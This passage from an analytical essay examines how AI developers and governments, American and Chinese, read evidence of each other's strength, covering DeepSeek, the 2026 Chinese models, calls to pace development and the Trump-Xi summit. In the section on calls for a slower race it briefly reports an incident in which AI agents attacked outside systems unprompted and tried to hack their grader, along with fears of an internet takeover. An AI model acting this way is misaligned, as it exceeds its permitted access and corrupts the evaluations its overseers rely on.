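It also left open why Mythos was better. If the improvement came mainly from an unusually large training run, a rival with enough chips could repeat it, and Anthropic's progress might return to its earlier, slower pace. If it came from better methods, the advantage could grow. Outsiders have tried to estimate the size of the run from Anthropic's total computing power, but they lack reliable figures for recent models.

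Companies can also plant leaks. Suppose a developer with a breakthrough has a 10% chance of suffering a real leak, and a developer without one has a 5% chance of planting a fake that looks the same. A rival who thought the chance of a breakthrough was 50% should raise that estimate to 67% after seeing a leak. If the chance of a fake were also 10%, the rival should not change the estimate.

Laboratories may plant leaks to look either stronger or weaker than they are, so a rival can't assume that every planted leak exaggerates. A laboratory gains by looking stronger if it wants to attract investors or make a distant competitor give up. One with a narrow lead may prefer to look weaker, because news of its progress could make a close competitor speed up.

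Bluffs are easier to expose in a commercial race than in a military one. A company that hints at a remarkable model has to sell one eventually, and customers will test it. But a secret government project may not have to show anything for years, as with Khrushchev's claims about his missiles.

Espionage gives better evidence than a leak, but only to one side. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 60%, for a total of 120%. A then breaks into B's systems and correctly learns that it is well ahead. A's estimate rises to 95% while B's stays at 60%, so the total rises to 155% and the two are further from a deal, even though A's information is accurate. A can't easily correct B's optimism, because explaining how it knows would reveal the break-in and prompt B to fix the vulnerability.

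The theft may also change the rivals' relative strength as well as reveal it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived, since a laggard can steal what it needs to catch up. They also warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Only its opponent would then know that the state had misjudged its own strength.

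## How AI rivals have responded to evidence of each other's strength

If AI results reveal relative strength the way battles can, one developer's surprising success should make its rivals less sure of winning and more willing to accept limits on the race. These effects can occur separately, since a company may race harder after losing confidence or ask for a slower race while still expecting to win. Developers and governments rarely publish estimates of their own chances, so most of the evidence comes from what executives and officials said before and after a rival's success, and from what they did next.

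### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on training V3, the model R1 was built on, which seemed tiny by American standards. A week later US stocks lost $1 trillion in a sell-off, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

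The main American positions were already in place. On 6 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former White House official Matt Pottinger had warned in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) that China was trying to catch up, and had called for strong export controls on chips. President Trump had just announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme.

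After the sell-off, Trump told American companies to be "laser-focused on competing to win" and called cheaper AI a positive development. Meyer (2025) thought DeepSeek had blindsided the administration. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised R1, promised that his company would "obviously deliver much better models," and said it would bring some releases forward (The Hill, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). Both men seem to have concluded that the American lead was smaller than they had thought, but neither suggested that America might lose, and both wanted to develop AI faster.

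It is hard to tell whether OpenAI sped up. The company released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days after Altman's post, but it had announced in December that it planned to release it around the end of January.

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release should have surprised nobody. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to about a quarter each year. V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models it was compared with were developed, and he judged it about as good as a model that would have cost half as much as they did. On the usual trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the figure was $40 million, an eighth of it is $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek spent. Amodei did find it new that a Chinese company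 was the first to show the expected saving.

He also thought people had reacted to the wrong model. DeepSeek's real engineering advances were in V3, which had come out a month before R1 without causing alarm. If he was right, the market reacted more to the attention a release attracted than to what it revealed about DeepSeek's abilities.

Amodei had a commercial reason to play down DeepSeek, a competitor, but he still treated China as a serious threat, writing that the release made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago." This is hard to reconcile with his claim that DeepSeek was on trend, because a result that everyone should have expected is not a reason to change policy. His better argument was that each chip becomes more valuable as training becomes more efficient. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive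 in 2026 or 2027, and he thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

In most bargaining models, a leader who learns that its lead is small can only moderate its demands. The United States could also try to restore its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Suppose American officials put their country's chance of winning at 80%, Chinese officials put theirs at 50%, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize by racing on. A deal is possible only if the two estimates total 120% or less, and these total 130%. A strong Chinese model then lowers the American estimate to 65% and the total to 115%, so a deal becomes possible. But if American officials expect tighter chip controls to bring their chances back up to 80%, and Chinese officials stay at 50% because they expect to manage without the chips, the total returns to 130%.

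The controls prevent a deal here because the two sides disagree about their effects. If Chinese officials agreed that the controls would hurt them, their own estimate would fall to 35% and the total would stay at 115%. Both sides had grounds to disagree. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that by June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan had trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The model was soon among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though its popularity there does not prove that it matched the best American systems.

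The American government did not follow Amodei's advice consistently. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that DeepSeek's success had led lawmakers and companies to call for tighter controls. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Amodei had wanted banned, but it reversed the decision in July. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on 2 December that access to advanced chips was still the most important factor America controlled that could let China close the gap. He added that Anthropic had cut off customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

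Trade negotiations with Beijing and Nvidia's interest in selling chips explain these reversals better than new estimates of Chinese strength, which had not obviously changed. The reversals weren't a step towards settlement either, since China did not agree to limit its AI development in exchange for the chips.

Spending rose as well. Amodei argued that companies put any saving from efficiency into training smarter models, because smarter models are so valuable. Two weeks after R1 appeared, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024. Alphabet had probably settled most of that budget earlier, so the figure is evidence only that DeepSeek's success did not discourage it from spending.

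The episode brought the rivals' views of their relative strength somewhat closer together, since Americans who had thought China was far behind changed their minds. But they responded to a closer race by trying to win it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links this response to a belief among many American policymakers that whoever first builds something like AGI will win outright. Someone who believes this has more reason to speed up when a rival is close than when it is far behind.

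After an international summit in Paris in February 2025, the American company Anthropic also called for more urgency about the risks of AI. In the same statement, it argued that democracies had to keep the lead.

### The Chinese models of 2026

The Chinese releases of summer 2026 were stronger evidence than R1, because there were several of them and government institutes tested them. American reactions again showed no doubt that the United States would win. The White House science adviser accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. The accusation may be true, but it is also convenient, because an American official who believes it can accept every score and remain just as confident of winning.

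Attributing China's progress to copying also leads to a different policy. If China is catching up through its own research, the United States might have to share the prize, but if China is copying, the United States can try to stop the copying. In September 2026 Amodei called for stronger measures against distillation and for continued chip controls, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic described America's main task as not squandering the advantage it already had.

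Chinese developers have sometimes been much less confident than Americans feared. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. If Chinese leaders shared that view and American leaders were certain of winning, the two sides' estimates of their own chances would add up to less than 120%. If each side would also lose a tenth of the prize by racing on, a deal could leave both better off, but the race continued.

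Lin was an engineer speaking for himself, and he spoke before the summer's releases. Still, his estimate is a reason not to assume that the race continues because both sides expect to win, since a developer with a one-in-five chance of taking the lead can make good money in second place.

Chinese commentary was more confident by September. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted analysts who thought American restrictions could not stop China's open-source models. Its main evidence was that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads, more than the American share, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People naturally download free models more than closed ones, so this figure is weak evidence of which country has the most capable systems.

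The two countries may be measuring success differently. Gul writes that American companies are trying to build AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading AI through its economy. An American who counts capabilities and a Chinese official who counts users could then each correctly believe that their own country is winning. Rivals who want different things should find it easier to divide them. But if AGI would also let its owner dominate the economy, the official has misjudged the contest, and seeing more downloads won't correct that mistake.

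The number of Chinese developers also makes it harder for American companies to learn how strong their rivals are. In a war, the same two armies usually meet again, so each battle is evidence about the next. But an American company that has carefully measured Moonshot's ability still knows little about what an unfamiliar company will release next year. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai grew out of a university, and Meituan had no reputation in AI when it released LongCat.

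### Companies that stopped competing

Companies can leave a race for powerful AI more easily than countries can, and leaving is the closest most companies come to a settlement. Inflection AI turned from building leading models to selling AI services to businesses after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. In early 2025 the Chinese company 01.AI stopped training its largest models and began building its services on DeepSeek's models.

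01.AI is the better example of learning from a rival, because it gave up its own largest models for those of a company that had just done better. The cost of the next model could also explain both cases, since a start-up may be sure of its engineers' skill and still be unable to pay for the chips. Both companies also conceded without getting the others to slow down, so the race continued without them.

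Anthropic's dealings with Elon Musk's SpaceX come closer to dividing the prize. SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, which competes with Anthropic, though Gul doesn't include it among the three companies he sees as contesting the frontier. According to the Global Times, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. SpaceX therefore gains from Anthropic's growth, which should make losing less painful. But the arrangement doesn't require either company to hold anything back, and it gives the stronger one more chips. SpaceX may also have made the deal simply because it had computers to spare.

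New companies have kept entering, including a food-delivery company and Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter. These entries suggest that strong results do not generally persuade weaker competitors to give up. They also fit the point from innovation contests that one competitor's success shows others that the goal is within reach.

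A company can also hold back a product for reasons unrelated to its rivals' strength. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, paused the worldwide release of its video generator Seedance in 2026 because Hollywood studios had threatened to sue.

### The calls for a slower race

In 2026 people inside the leading American companies began asking for restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

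Four days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. The agents had also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

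Amodei dismissed the 2023 proposals for a pause because the models of that time were too limited for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By the time he made his own call, the danger had changed, and so had what researchers could do about it. Neither reason concerns who is ahead, so his call is weak evidence for convergence. He had also argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for AI. That essay appeared in June, before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the model's success cannot have been what first worried him.

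The danger can still make a settlement easier, as exhaustion does in a war, without changing anyone's estimate of who would win.

Amodei treats relative strength as a limit on how far to slow down. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If the companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows the leader to be more cautious. On this reasoning, evidence that China is catching up is a reason for less restraint.

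The limit also conflicts with Amodei's goal. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. Without Chinese cooperation, American companies could gain a year only if chip controls or some other measure made the lead much longer. And if officials believed the lead was eight months when it was three, a six-month delay would leave American companies three months behind.

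*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, endorsed the essay within an hour, and that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the same day. Their agreement reveals little about how each rated his own chances. A company that is ahead might want a slower race to preserve its lead, while one that is behind might want time to catch up. Rivals could therefore support the same slowdown because each is optimistic about what it will do for them, even though they can't both be right.

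Critics thought the leaders had selfish motives. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Global Times pointed out that the essay appeared the day after news of the share sale, and quoted an analyst who saw it as an attempt to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was either a bid for regulation that would protect them or an election stunt.

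Another explanation is political. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that companies may have seen a public commitment to safety as the only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they had no part in setting.

Sacks's challenge applies Fearon's point about boasts to promises of restraint. An essay is easy to publish, so only actions that require a sacrifice are good evidence of sincerity. The companies' actions in September were mixed evidence. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public so that it could make confident decisions about safety, but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did.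 This promise gives up real privacy, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to train its models more slowly.

Some of the evidence against the companies is weaker than it looks. The Global Times cited OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as a sign of insincerity, but OpenAI released it in early September, before Altman endorsed the call. Amodei had also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others, so his second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits. He thought some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without the government's support.

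The companies did reach one agreement that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, so this too was a response to danger. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

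The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, but if such a limit were set later, its auditors could check whether companies were keeping to it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November by proposing legislation. His five principles were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. One speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

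A single wait of that length would fit within even the shortest estimates of the American lead. Two in a year would total four to six months, longer than some of those estimates. The lead might shrink by less than that, because a company could continue other research while it waited. But each good Chinese release would make such a rule harder to defend.

### The summit between Trump and Xi

Governments moved more cautiously than companies. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 24 September for his second summit with Trump that year. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs,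 although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit also began a formal dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved. The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. The two governments did not need to agree on who was ahead to set up the incident channel, because each, whether ahead or behind, would want to hear about a runaway system in the other's laboratories.

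Limits on AI development would affect who wins the race, and the Chinese response to Amodei's proposal for them was hostile. His September essay asked the United States to seek China's agreement to a slower pace, but it also argued that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the chip controls should stay. Asked about this on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm efforts to govern AI. Analysts quoted in the Global Times thought the real aim was to preserve America's advantage.

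They had some reason to think so, whatever Amodei's motives were. If both countries slowed down equally, China would remain behind. If the United States also kept its best chips from China, China could fall further behind while keeping its promise to slow down. A Chinese leader could refuse such a deal for that reason alone, even if he accepted every American estimate of the gap. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in November, but he still wanted the United States to keep withholding its best chips. Neither government had yet offered the other a concession that would change who was likely to win.
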